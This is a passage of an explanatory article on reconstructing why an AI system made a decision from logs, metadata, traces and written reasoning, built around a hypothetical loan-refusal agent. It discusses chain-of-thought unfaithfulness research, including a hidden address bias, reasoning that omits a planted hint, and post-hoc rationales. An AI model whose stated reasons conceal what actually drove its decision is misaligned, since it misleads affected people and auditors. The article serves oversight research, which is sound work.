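# Explaining a model's decision from logs, metadata and traces

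## What an AI system's run leaves behind, and what "why" can mean

When an AI system declines a loan, flags a payment or deletes a file, the software around it usually records some of what happened. Explaining the decision from these records means using them to build a rationale, a statement that gives a person the reasons for the decision. Someone affected by the decision may want to contest it, while an engineer or auditor may want to know whether the system worked as its owner intended.

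Much of the recent work on this problem concerns agents, which are language models that work in several steps and can call tools, such as a database search or a payment system. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes the usual design as a model inside a "scaffold" of tools, prompts and feedback loops. One run may take a handful of model calls or thousands of steps, so an agent may take its last step because of something it read much earlier.

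The records are usually split between two organisations, the deployer and the model provider. The deployer, for instance a bank, puts the system to use. The model provider trains the model and often runs it on its own computers, in which case the deployer sends it text and gets text back. Some deployers instead download an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, and run it themselves, so they can keep all the records the provider would otherwise hold.

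In a hypothetical case, a lender handles loan applications with an agent built on a model rented from a provider. The agent reads an application, retrieves the applicant's credit file and the lender's policy text, reasons in writing, and calls a tool that records a refusal. The applicant then asks why the application was refused.

### The layers of record

The outermost layer is the text that goes in and the text that comes out. The input includes the application form, the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) and the configuration of the agent's tools. The lender can keep all of this because it passes through the lender's own software. The provider often keeps a copy temporarily. By default, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, keeps prompts and responses from its programming interface for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse. *Offering Zero Data Retention for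 frontier models* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes an arrangement for some customers under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses once it has processed the request. A lender with this arrangement has the only copy. Even under the default, the provider may have deleted its copy by the time a complaint arrives six weeks after the refusal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers store complete activity logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation needs them.

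Metadata describes the run rather than its content. It records which model version answered, when, with what settings and under whose permissions. OpenTelemetry, a project that standardises records of running software, names these fields in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which is still in development. One field records the model the deployer requested and another the model that responded, because a general name such as "gpt-4" can resolve to a dated version such as "gpt-4-0613". Other fields record the temperature, which sets how much chance enters the choice of each next word, and the seed, a number that makes repeated requests more likely to return the same result. The deployer's software, which makes the call to the model, writes these fields.

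By default, OpenTelemetry's scheme does not record the messages, the system prompt or the retrieved documents. These are "opt-in", partly because they are likely to contain personal information. A lender that kept the defaults could establish that a model call took place at 10:04 and how many tokens (words or fragments of words) it used, but would have no record of the text the model received or produced.

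The deployer normally holds the record of tool calls and retrievals, because the agent is querying the deployer's own systems. A useful entry has the tool's name, the arguments the agent passed and the result. OpenTelemetry calls for at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document, so a log can point to the lender's policy without preserving its wording. If the lender later revises the policy, the identifier may lead to the new text. Some tools run outside the deployer's systems. OpenAI deletes the working files of its hosted code tools when the session's container expires, and data sent to a third party's server falls under that party's retention rules.

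Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes before its answer. The deployer of a hosted model often cannot get it. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw text. The deployer can get a summary written by a different model, but many current models omit it unless the deployer requests it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which the deployer can request a summary and see a count of the tokens used, but cannot get the raw text. In one of its examples, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning that the customer never sees.

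Both companies can return the full reasoning in encrypted form, so that the deployer can send it back with the next request and the model can continue from where it was. A lender may therefore store the complete reasoning but be unable to read it. Open-weight models are the exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw reasoning of the company's open-weight models, a feature that its hosted models lack. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting security incidents that involve agents, recommends saving the reasoning tokens along with the rest of the run, but for a hosted model, only the provider can supply them in readable form.

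To produce text, a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through many layers. The numbers at each layer are the network's internal activations. They are computed on the machine that runs the model, which in the lender's case is the provider's. The provider rarely stores them. Size is one obstacle. A network with 80 layers, each passing on 8,192 numbers of two bytes, produces about 1.3 megabytes of activations per token. A run of 10,000 tokens would produce about 13 gigabytes, compared with perhaps 40 kilobytes for the text. The closest thing to stored internal state in OpenAI's retention terms is a cache of "key/value tensors", which are intermediate results kept so that the model doesn't have to process a repeated prompt from scratch. OpenAI encrypts this cache and keeps it for no more than 24 hours.

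### Log, trace and provenance graph

A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system writes while it runs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on AI logging, describes logs as made up of entries, each of which can include a timestamp, the entry's source, a code for the type of event and the data itself. The draft lists inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages and snapshots of "model state" as possible contents, so its definition does not exclude activations. The text reached its final-draft stage in spring 2026 but was not yet a finished standard that June, as Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026).

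For the loan, suppose that the lender has switched on content recording and reasoning summaries. Its log contains these lines:

| Time | Layer | What the entry holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04:01 | Input | Application for £12,000 over four years; income £2,500 a month |
| 10:04:02 | Retrieval | Credit file: debt payments £1,100 a month; no missed payments; home address |
| 10:04:03 | Retrieval | Policy, section 4.2: normally decline if debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income |
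| 10:04:04 | Metadata | Model version, temperature 0.2, response identifier, token counts |
| 10:04:09 | Written reasoning (summary) | Debt payments are 44 per cent of income, above the 40 per cent in section 4.2, so decline |
| 10:04:10 | Tool call and output | Record decision: declined, reason "section 4.2" |

In a real log, these six lines would be scattered among entries for other applicants. An execution trace, or trace, collects and links the model calls, tool calls and retrievals from one run, along with their inputs and outputs. The transcript is the readable text of a trace, which a person or another model would review.

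A provenance graph stores the trace as typed nodes and edges, where each edge records how two nodes are related. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the subject, divides the nodes into artifacts, which have content that can be compared with other content, and occurrences, which have an actor and a time. A flat log might put a database query and its result on one line. The graph separates them into a call and an output, joined by an edge of type "generate".

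The survey allows nine types of edge, in four families. Procedural edges (use, generate, update) record that a step took something in, produced something or replaced an older version. A derivation edge records that one piece of content was derived from another, as the 44 per cent figure was from the income and the debt payments. Semantic edges (support, contradict, invalidate) record what one piece of content establishes about another. Causal edges (trigger, depend-on) record that a step would not have happened, or would have gone differently, without something else. The survey deliberately has no edge for "came before". The agent retrieved the credit file one second before the policy text, but that doesn't show whether either retrieval depended on the other.

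The edges also differ in how they can be established. The software that runs the agent can record most procedural edges automatically, but a person or a model has to judge whether one text supports another. Establishing causal dependence generally takes further work, such as removing an element and running the case again, except where the software itself starts a step in response to an event. Wang and colleagues use a separate label, "declared", for links that rest only on the agent's own report. The reason code in the last line of the loan log is one such link. The log proves that the agent entered "section 4.2" in the field, but not that section 4.2 influenced its decision.

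### Three senses of "why"

The applicant's question can now mean at least three things. First, the applicant may be asking what happened. The agent read the application, retrieved two documents, produced some reasoning and recorded a refusal at 10:04:10. A complete trace is enough to answer this if nobody has altered it, and an applicant who reads the lender's trace is trusting the lender on that point. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signatures or other protection against tampering in the descriptions of the recording systems they reviewed.

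"Why" may instead be a question about grounds, the facts and rules that support a decision, whether or not they caused it. Here the grounds are that £1,100 is 44 per cent of £2,500 and that section 4.2 normally requires a refusal above 40 per cent. They would support the refusal even if a clerk had decided it by tossing a coin. Anyone with the two documents can check them without knowing anything about the model.

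The applicant may instead be asking what caused the refusal. This is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened in the same case had one thing been different. For example, would the agent still have declined if the debt payments had been £700, or if the policy retrieval had failed? A log of the original run, however detailed, does not contain the answer, because the question is about a run that never took place.

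Official guidance does not always keep these meanings apart. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines a "rationale explanation" as giving "the reasons that led to a decision", which sounds causal. But the same guidance describes the primary aim of explaining as justifying the result to the person it affects, which means giving grounds for it. Its separate "data explanation" covers which data went into a decision and how, so it mostly describes what happened. An organisation could satisfy much of this guidance by explaining the loan decision without examining what caused it.

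The difference matters most when an explanation looks good. For example, the explanation "The agent declined the loan because debt payments took 44 per cent of income and the policy says normally to decline above 40 per cent" is trace-faithful, because everything in it comes from the trace and it omits nothing that a reader of the trace would call essential. An explanation citing missed payments would not be trace-faithful, since the credit file lists none.

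Suppose that the model had learned in training a tendency to refuse people from a certain district, and that the home address in the credit file triggered it, though the trace does not show this. The agent would have approved the loan if the address had been different, using the discretion that the word "normally" allows, and with the actual address it would have refused even at a debt ratio of 30 per cent. A causally faithful explanation names what in fact produced the decision. Here that was the address, so the sentence about debt payments is not causally faithful. The grounds for refusal still hold, and every line of the log is still accurate. A run in which the debt ratio did decide the outcome could have left the same six lines.

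A model's written reasoning does not establish which of the two runs took place. Wang and colleagues treat it as something the model produced rather than an observation of the computation behind the answer, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on an item it never mentions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* gives it more weight because intent often appears in the reasoning before any action reflects it. Both views can be right, since written reasoning can be a useful warning sign in many cases even if it is sometimes wrong about the cause of a particular decision.

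### Five views of what an explanation must rest on

People who work on these explanations disagree about what evidence an explanation needs, and five views recur. Some hold that a complete, well-organised trace is enough, and that a method for turning it into plain text will yield the explanation. Others look to the model's own words, either the reasoning it wrote before answering or the account it gives when asked afterwards. Some researchers locate the reason in the network activations that carried the decision, and treat any text as second-hand evidence. Others think only an intervention shows the cause, so the lender has to change the address or the debt figure, run the case again and see whether the application is still refused. And some argue that the applicant is owed the grounds for the decision, meaning facts and rules that can be checked and contested, rather than an account of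 what caused it inside the model.

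## The view that a good record is enough

On this view, the lender can answer the applicant from its own files. The trace contains the application, the two retrieved documents, the calculation and the refusal, so the lender only has to pick out the parts that matter and put them into plain English. It does not need to see inside the model, which the provider would not allow anyway, or rely on the model's own account. As long as nobody has altered the log, an applicant or auditor who doubts a sentence in the explanation can look up the entry behind it.

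The idea goes back about fifty years, to programs whose records contained the whole of their reasoning.

### MYCIN and the history tree

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind a severe infection and recommend antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted mainly of about 600 if-then rules that its builders had drawn up with specialists. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could identify one, and each unsettled condition in those rules became a new goal. It settled a goal by trying more rules or by prompting the doctor to type an answer.

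*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the record that MYCIN kept as it ran, called the history tree. Each node represented a goal and listed the rules MYCIN had tried for it, whether each had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. When a rule led to a new goal, the new node was placed below the one that listed the rule.

Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY, and the program would climb the tree to the goal that the question served. HOW went the other way, from a conclusion down to whatever had established it. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, question 15 asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN replied that the answer would help to determine the organism's category. It then printed the rule it was trying, Rule 037, which in simplified form runs:

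*If the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, then conclude with certainty 0.8 that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.*

MYCIN listed the first three conditions as already established, so the doctor could see that only the hospital question remained. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN explained that the category would help to determine the organism's identity, using Rule 003. The doctor then typed HOW to ask where the oxygen finding had come from, and MYCIN cited Rule 027, which had supported it with a certainty of 0.8. When asked HOW about the staining result, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the doctor had answered.

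These explanations were good because the tree recorded the steps that produced the answer. MYCIN reached a diagnosis only through its rules and the doctor's replies. The rules were also easy to put into English, since their authors had built them from 60 basic functions, each with its own template. Anyone with the full set of rules could even answer counterfactual questions. For example, if the patient had caught the infection in hospital, Rule 037 would have failed, and they could work out what the other rules would have concluded. A trace-faithful explanation of a MYCIN decision was therefore causally faithful too.

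The loan trace looks similar because it also goes from facts through a calculation to a conclusion. The line in the log about 44 per cent and section 4.2 even reads much like Rule 037, but no software looked up that line and applied it. The step from that line to the refusal took place inside the network.

### What MYCIN's rules left out

MYCIN's explanations also had a gap, which became obvious when people tried to teach with them. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule kept MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. This reason appeared nowhere in the program, so MYCIN could not give the reason for the rule it cited. A student who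 had only the rule could not tell when an exception might be reasonable.

The order of MYCIN's questions raised a different problem. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered the rules. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids simply because the rule on alcoholism was number 535 and the rule on steroids was number 543. That explanation is causally faithful, but it does not help a student who wants to know which a doctor should check first. The steroids rule itself tested whether the patient had meningitis before testing whether the infection was bacterial. That order did have a medical reason, but MYCIN had no record of it.

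Clancey concluded that the rules needed to be supplemented with three kinds of knowledge: why a rule is true, how diseases and findings fit into larger classes, and what plan guides the order of investigation. Asking doctors would not always have supplied this knowledge, because they often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or gave a justification so hesitantly that they had plainly not been using it to make decisions.

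Swartout worked on the same difficulty in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of a heart drug. An English translation of such a program's code or traces could describe what it did but not why, because its builders had never written down their reasons for designing it that way. Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) generated the advisory program from a store of medical facts and general treatment principles, and recorded how each part of the program followed from them. An explanation could then give the medical reason for the code.

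In *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992), Wick and Thompson built a system that took a program's conclusion and constructed a new argument for it from a separate body of knowledge, rather than using the trace as the source of the explanation. They modelled this on human experts, who often explain a conclusion with a tidier argument than the one that led them to it. The result could be easier to follow, but it could include steps that the original program had never taken.

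A defender of records can accept what Clancey and Swartout found, because both in effect asked for a larger record. The lender could similarly store the reasons for the 40 per cent limit alongside section 4.2. Wick and Thompson's approach is harder to reconcile with this view, because an argument constructed afterwards may give good grounds for a refusal but would mislead an applicant who read it as an account of what the system did.

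### From log to sentence

Few modern systems keep anything like a history tree, so someone has to connect the log entries before using them to explain a decision. PROV, a 2013 World Wide Web Consortium standard, provides a vocabulary for describing these connections. It has three types of node: entities, such as a document or a decision; activities, such as a credit check; and agents, which can be any person, organisation or software responsible for something. Its relations include "used" (an activity used an entity), "was generated by" (an activity produced an entity), "was derived from" (one entity came from another) and "was attributed to" (an agent is responsible for an entity).

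Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, use PROV to produce explanations that an organisation knows in advance it will have to give. A legal or business expert first lists these explanations and, for each one, sets out the information it must contain and a model sentence. Data engineers then build the software that fills in the sentence for each decision. Their main example is a bank that refuses a credit card application after consulting a credit agency. For the hypothetical loan, the stages would look like this:

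| Stage | What the engineers prepare once | What it yields for the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Log | A list of values that the lender's software must record | Debt payments £1,100; income £2,500; policy section 4.2; outcome "declined" |
| Provenance | A template with blanks: a decision derives from certain financial records and a policy section, and a named system is responsible for it | A graph that links this refusal to this applicant's records and to section 4.2 |
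| Query | A search that starts at a decision and follows derivation links back to the records behind it | The debt payments and the income |
| Sentence | A grammatical structure with blanks, and wording for each type of reader | "We declined your application after considering your debt payments and your income." |

The lender's software only has to log the values that fill the blanks. A separate service stores them and builds the graph if someone asks for an explanation. The last stage uses a conventional language-generation library. A small dictionary changes "your credit score" to "the borrower's credit score" when the reader works for the bank. Huynh and colleagues chose not to use generative AI for this stage because a legally required explanation must not contain invented statements.

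The effort was modest. For a second case, the allocation of school places, the engineers produced 12 sentences in about 3.2 person-days, or roughly two hours each. The credit card case took 29.6 person-days for 34 sentences, partly because the team was still building its tools. Both figures are estimates based on the dates of code changes. The engineers also wrote the paper, and they worked with simulated decisions rather than a live system. Twelve staff at a credit agency and a local education authority gave very positive feedback on the explanations, but the group included no applicants or parents.

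The engineers had to revise earlier work 13 times. Sometimes a sentence needed a fact that the provenance did not contain, so they extended the templates to capture it. Even a careful record may lack what an explanation needs if nobody planned for that explanation.

A more serious weakness is the system's wording. An applicant may read that a late payment "impacted" their credit score. The query behind that sentence looks for credit records that the decision derives from, and engineers write those derivation links into the template before anyone applies. The link would therefore appear whether the late payment changed the decision or the bank would have refused the applicant anyway. This matters less for a conventional credit score, because an engineer can read the formula and check how much a late payment counts. With a language model, the link may show only that the record was in the model's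 input. Huynh and colleagues say their workflow does not try to explain how a model works internally. They suggest adding the results of other methods to the graph, or simulating altered cases and comparing their provenance with that of the real case.

### Evidence that supports and evidence that influences

Wang and colleagues distinguish between evidence supporting a decision and evidence influencing it, a distinction that the word "impacted" blurs. Either can occur without the other. People judge support by reading the documents and applying a standard fixed in advance. To test for influence, they generally have to change the evidence and run the case again.

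The survey's "support" and "contradict" links have no counterpart in PROV, because PROV's relations record how things came about and never compare their contents. Wang and colleagues also define a reduced version of the provenance graph, which they call evidence tracing, for readers who want to know what justified a decision. It keeps the semantic and derivation links and drops the procedural and causal ones. If content could have passed from a document to a claim through a step of the run, but nobody has judged whether the document supports the claim, the reduced graph gains a "support-candidate" link, which marks the pair for someone to judge. In their worked example, the reduction keeps seven of the 20 links and adds four support-candidate links.

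Nobody can reverse this reduction, because many different runs lead to the same evidence graph. In the loan case, the evidence graph would be the same whether the debt ratio or the address decided the outcome, because the credit file and section 4.2 support the refusal in both runs. The full graph would differ between the runs only if someone had added a link showing that the refusal depended on the address, and nothing in the log would prompt them to do so. The log shows that the software gave the model the whole credit file. Such "use" links include every document that influenced a step, along with any that made no difference to it.

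Influence without support can also come from an error. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that acts because of a false item in its memory. The graph should show that the item triggered the action, whether or not it also supported the action. When someone discovers the mistake, they add links to show that new evidence contradicts the item and invalidates the claims that relied on it. The trigger link stays, so a later reader can see that the item drove the action and that it was false.

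In the survey, Wang and colleagues advise organisations that want auditable agents to log steps rather than individual tokens, because finer logging reveals no new kind of relation. They would spend the money instead on the ability to rerun cases and on a written procedure by which people judge support. This advice counts heavily against the idea that a sufficiently detailed record contains the cause, especially since it comes from researchers who study records. The view still holds in a narrower form, because a record can show what information the agent had and what it did, and a reader can then judge whether the information justified the action.

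### A report on an agent's run

Much earlier work on agents' traces helps engineers find the step where a run went wrong. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) want to give ordinary users a faithful account of any run, including successful ones. Their pipeline produces a structured report, which an auditor can check against the trace, and then a short narrative based only on the report.

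The pipeline first converts the trace into a standard sequence of steps, labeling each as a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection, error or final response. Tool inputs and outputs get separate labels because the agent writes the inputs, while the outputs come from outside.

The next stage breaks the user's goal into requirements, each small enough to check separately. For the loan, one requirement might be to establish the applicant's monthly debt payments. For each requirement, the report then records three things at every step:

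- whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled, which Vineis and colleagues call its behavioural commitment;
- whether the agent's own text, such as its reasoning or a tool input, contains evidence that settles it (internal evidence);
- whether a tool or other outside source has returned evidence that settles it (external evidence).

Each of these is a yes or a no, which gives eight combinations, each with its own label. The last column shows what each label would mean for the requirement about debt payments.

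| Agent acts as if settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | The agent relies on £1,100, which appears in both its reasoning and the credit file |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | The agent relies on £1,100, which appears only in its reasoning |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | The agent relies on £1,100, which appears only in the credit file |
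| No | No | No | Genuine gap | The trace contains no figure, and the agent keeps looking |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | The trace contains no figure, but the agent proceeds as if it had one |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | The reasoning gives the figure, but the agent keeps looking |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | The credit file gives the figure, but the agent keeps looking |
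| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | Both give the figure, but the agent keeps looking |

Vineis and colleagues treat the first four rows as cases in which behaviour matches the evidence, and the other four as mismatches. Counting "self grounded" as a match is generous, because an agent that invented the figure of £1,100 in its reasoning and then acted on it would receive this label. A reader who knows the scheme can at least tell from the label that nothing outside the agent backs the figure.

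A language model proposes the entries, and for every "yes" it must point to the item in the trace that shows it. Ordinary software then rejects pointers to items that do not exist or are of the wrong type, such as the agent's own search terms offered as external evidence. An optional check tests whether the text at that point implies the requirement. Without a valid pointer, the entry stays at "no". Fixed rules then assign the labels and list what changed between steps. Finally, the language model writes the narrative from the report alone and is instructed to add nothing to it.

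The pointer checks make the report much easier to audit, but it still depends on a model's judgement of what the requirements are and what the agent's next action implies about them. A pointer proves that a passage exists, but people may still disagree about what the passage means.

### How well the reports matched the traces

Vineis and colleagues tested the pipeline on 548 traces of agents answering questions from two public benchmarks, GAIA and HotpotQA. Many of the questions required several steps and tools such as web search or a calculator. For comparison, they gave the trace to the same language model and prompted it directly, either to fill in the report format in one go or to write a narrative without any report. For 32 of the traces, which came from 12 questions, an annotator also built a reference report by hand.

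A report's score was the share of entries in the human reference that it reproduced. An entry counted as wrong if even one label or pointer differed. The pipeline averaged 0.816 and direct prompting 0.061, and 74 per cent of the directly prompted reports scored zero. The pipeline did best on traces from an agent that alternated between reasoning and tool use (0.904). It did worst on the eight traces from TRAIL, an existing collection (0.644). Those traces mostly contain the agent's internal reasoning and show no explicit calls to outside tools. The sample is small, but the result fits a method that needs recorded evidence to point to.

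The gap between 0.816 and 0.061 probably overstates the difference a user would notice. When the pipeline's narrator worked from the directly prompted reports, human raters still found 27 of its 31 narratives at least partly faithful to the trace. A report can evidently fail a strict entry-by-entry comparison and still support a roughly accurate narrative. Omissions were a bigger problem, as raters judged 48 per cent of these narratives sufficiently complete, against 94 per cent of those based on the pipeline's own reports.

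Writing the narrative straight from the trace worked much worse. Human raters gave a positive overall verdict to 97 per cent of the full pipeline's narratives but only 31 per cent of the direct ones. They rated 73 per cent of the direct narratives as reasonably complete, but found 46 per cent unfaithful to the trace. A lender that pastes its log into a chatbot and asks for a summary could easily get one that reads like a full account but is partly wrong. The sample is small, but across 26 pairs of narratives and four criteria, the pipeline won 80 comparisons, tied 23 and lost one.

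Vineis and colleagues used a different language model as a judge to cover the whole set of traces, but its verdicts deserve less weight. Of the 23 direct narratives that both the judge and humans rated for overall quality, the judge approved 83 per cent and the humans 22 per cent. Across all the methods, the judge flagged only 11 of the 33 narratives that humans had rated poorly overall, and 9 of the 25 that they had found incomplete. It did better on faithfulness when it could compare a narrative with the pipeline's structured report, flagging 14 of the 16 narratives that humans had found unfaithful. But the published percentages imply that it also rejected about 20 narratives that humans had accepted, which is more than half of its rejections.

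The tests covered only question answering, where it is fairly clear what the agent has to find out. Vineis and colleagues also say that the pipeline can explain only behaviour and evidence recorded in the trace, a limit that no improvement in the pipeline would remove. The loan case shows that even recording everything would not be enough. The applicant's address is in the trace, as part of the credit file. But the requirements come from the user's goal, and deciding an application under the lending policy gives no reason to create a requirement about the address. The report would therefore mark the refusal as well grounded even if the address, rather than the debt ratio, had decided it.

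### A complete trace is not yet a description

A lender with a perfect trace of every decision its agent ever made would still need a way to describe what the agent does. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) shows why this is a separate task. Liu studied small neural networks that had learned by trial and error to control simulated objects, such as a cart balancing a pole. The records were about as good as records can be, since a verifier could detect later edits and re-execute every recorded action to confirm its result. Yet the trace from one training run contained about 97,646 steps, far too many for a person to read. Two such traces can be compared only by checking for exact matches, and a trace doesn't show how the network would act in situations it never met.

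Liu therefore condensed the traces into rules. Liu divided each measurement, such as the angle of the pole, into four ranges and counted what the network did in each combination of ranges. A combination became a rule if the network took the same action in at least 70 per cent of the cases and at least eight times. Liu did this for eight networks that had learned the same task independently, and compared each pair. On average, two networks shared 56 per cent of the rules that either had. Despite this overlap, the paired networks chose the same action in new situations only 51.4 per cent of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance.

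Liu concludes that auditability consists of several properties that need separate tests, including whether the trace is intact, how many situations the rules cover, and whether networks with similar rules act alike. Passing one test does not count as passing another, and an intact trace does not establish a causal explanation. Liu did not try other numbers of ranges, so the choice of four may have affected the result. The networks in the experiment are also far simpler than a language model.

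The lender still faces the underlying problem. It might read a thousand refusals and summarise them as "the agent declines applicants whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income". That summary could match every decision in the log and still be wrong about the next applicant, if the agent was responding to something else that happened to accompany high debt. MYCIN's users did not face this risk, because the rules in its explanations were the ones the program would run on the next patient.

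## The view that the model's own words give the reason

Unlike MYCIN, a language model has no rule it can print to show what produced an answer. It does produce text about its own decisions, though, and it is natural to treat that text as the explanation. In the loan case, the agent wrote that debt payments were 44 per cent of income and then recorded a refusal. The lender could also ask the agent afterwards why it had refused and get a fluent reply within seconds.

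Three kinds of text can look like a system's account of its decision. Written reasoning comes before the answer and can affect the decision, because the model takes it as input while producing the rest of its output. A self-explanation answers a question asked afterward, so it comes too late to affect the decision. A learned rationale comes from a separate model trained on people's explanations of similar actions. In a log, any of them might begin "I declined because", but the reasons for believing them differ greatly.

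### Rationales learned from people

Learned rationales have the weakest link to the decision. In *Rationalization* (2017), Harrison, Ehsan and colleagues proposed explaining an agent's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". Their agent played Frogger, an arcade game about guiding a frog across a busy road and a river.

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes how researchers collected the data for the later experiments. People played the game and said aloud why they were making each move. Speech recognition software transcribed the comments, and the players then stepped through their moves and corrected the text. In the first phase, 12 players supplied 225 action-rationale pairs. The researchers added artificial pairs, using a grammar that turned events in the game into sentences like the players' own.

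In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan and colleagues (2019) trained a network to produce sentences giving reasons for a game-playing agent's moves. They borrowed the technique from machine translation, using the state of the game as input in place of foreign-language text. One version of the network received the same seven-by-seven-square view of the game as the agent.

In one user study, 53 people watched videos of three agents that explained their moves in different styles. The researchers asked how much confidence the explanations inspired and whether they seemed human-like and easy to understand. AIwire's *AI Agent Provides Rationale Behind Decisions*, a news report on the work, quotes the finding that participants preferred detailed rationales when the context allowed, because these helped them form a stable picture of the agent's behaviour.

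As Ehsan and colleagues say, these results establish that the rationales were plausible. The results are not evidence about whether the rationales were causally faithful. The generator had learned what a human player would say in a given position, so it could give a sensible reason for a move that the agent had made for a bad reason. The preference for more detailed rationales is a little worrying, because they were no better connected to the agent's decisions.

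A similar worry applies to language models in general. They learn from human writing, which includes many explanations of why people did things. A model trained on many loan refusal letters can produce a convincing reason for refusing a loan, whether or not that reason influenced its decision.

### Problems that need written steps

Written reasoning is much more likely to be part of the cause, at least on hard problems. Most language models use a design called the transformer, which passes text through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. Within one pass, information can only move up the stack. To use a result from the top layer at the bottom, the model has to write a token and read it on the next pass. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the stack allows, the model has to pass some intermediate results through the text it writes.

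Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do between points people can interpret, such as written tokens. They calculate it by breaking the network into simple operations and counting those that must happen one after another. Multiplications that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because the network can add them in pairs.

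The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two middle layers of four units each, and one output. The first middle layer multiplies and then applies a simple function, which takes two steps. The second takes four steps: one to multiply, two to add four numbers, and one to apply the function. The output layer multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes three steps. The total depth is nine.

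For the smallest of the four Google Gemma 3 models examined, the same method gives a depth of 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* steps, where *T* is the number of tokens, or 4,490 steps at the maximum length. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters but only about 2.6 times the depth, at 11,662 steps. These figures are upper bounds, because the same computation might be arranged to take fewer steps.

The argument depends on the design of the model. In a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one token to the next, the depth grows in proportion to the text's length. Some proposed designs would also let a model feed its internal numbers back to itself instead of writing tokens, which could remove the need for readable reasoning. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a related measure and find that it has grown only slowly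 among open-weight models in recent years. They want developers to report it for their models.

None of this helps much to explain the loan decision, because the agent only had to do one division and compare the result with 40 per cent. A model can probably do that without writing anything down.

Experiments also suggest that models rely on their written steps mainly when a task is hard for them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems a model had solved correctly and corrupted one step of its reasoning, for instance by changing a 2 to a 7. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. A wrong final answer suggested the model had followed the corrupted text. If the answer was still right, the model had either corrected the error or found the answer without relying on that step.

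The corrupted step led Gemma-2-9B, a small model, to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school maths problems, 22.3 per cent on exam questions from many subjects and 40.9 per cent on a set of harder reasoning puzzles. The kind of error mattered much less than the task. Numerical errors, for example, misled the model in 3.9 per cent of cases in school maths and 64.5 per cent in multi-step arithmetic.

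Llama-3.1-8B also followed errors more often on harder tasks. A third model, trained specifically for reasoning, seldom followed them on any task. The rates are uncertain, because human annotators who checked a random sample found the effect in 24 per cent of the hardest cases, compared with 44 per cent according to the automatic labels. The annotators still found it more often on harder tasks. All three models have fewer than ten billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in the much larger models that companies now use as agents.

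*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports, for some larger models, the share of written steps that a model needs to reach its answer. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained for reasoning, the share was 74 to 88 per cent on five of six tasks but 24 per cent on medical exam questions. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, it was below 18 per cent. Claude Opus answered 86 to 96 per cent of the questions correctly, so its written steps looked like a sound derivation even though they contributed little to the result.

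*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats necessity and completeness as independent properties, so reasoning can be necessary for an answer and still omit information from the prompt that affected it. The lending agent might need its written arithmetic to get the ratio right, but not mention that the applicant's address determined how it used the discretion allowed by the word "normally". Passing Jia and Mu's test would not rule this out.

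### Planting a hint

To find omissions of this kind, researchers need cases in which they already know something that influenced the answer. The usual method is to supply the influence themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used multiple-choice questions with four options and proceeded as follows:

1. Ask the model the question and record its answer and reasoning.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, chosen at random. One hint tells the model that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
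3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in the hinted run acknowledges the hint.

The comparison in the third step is evidence that the hint affected the answer, because the researcher changed only the hint. If the model argues for C using only the facts of the question, its reasoning has left out something that made a difference.

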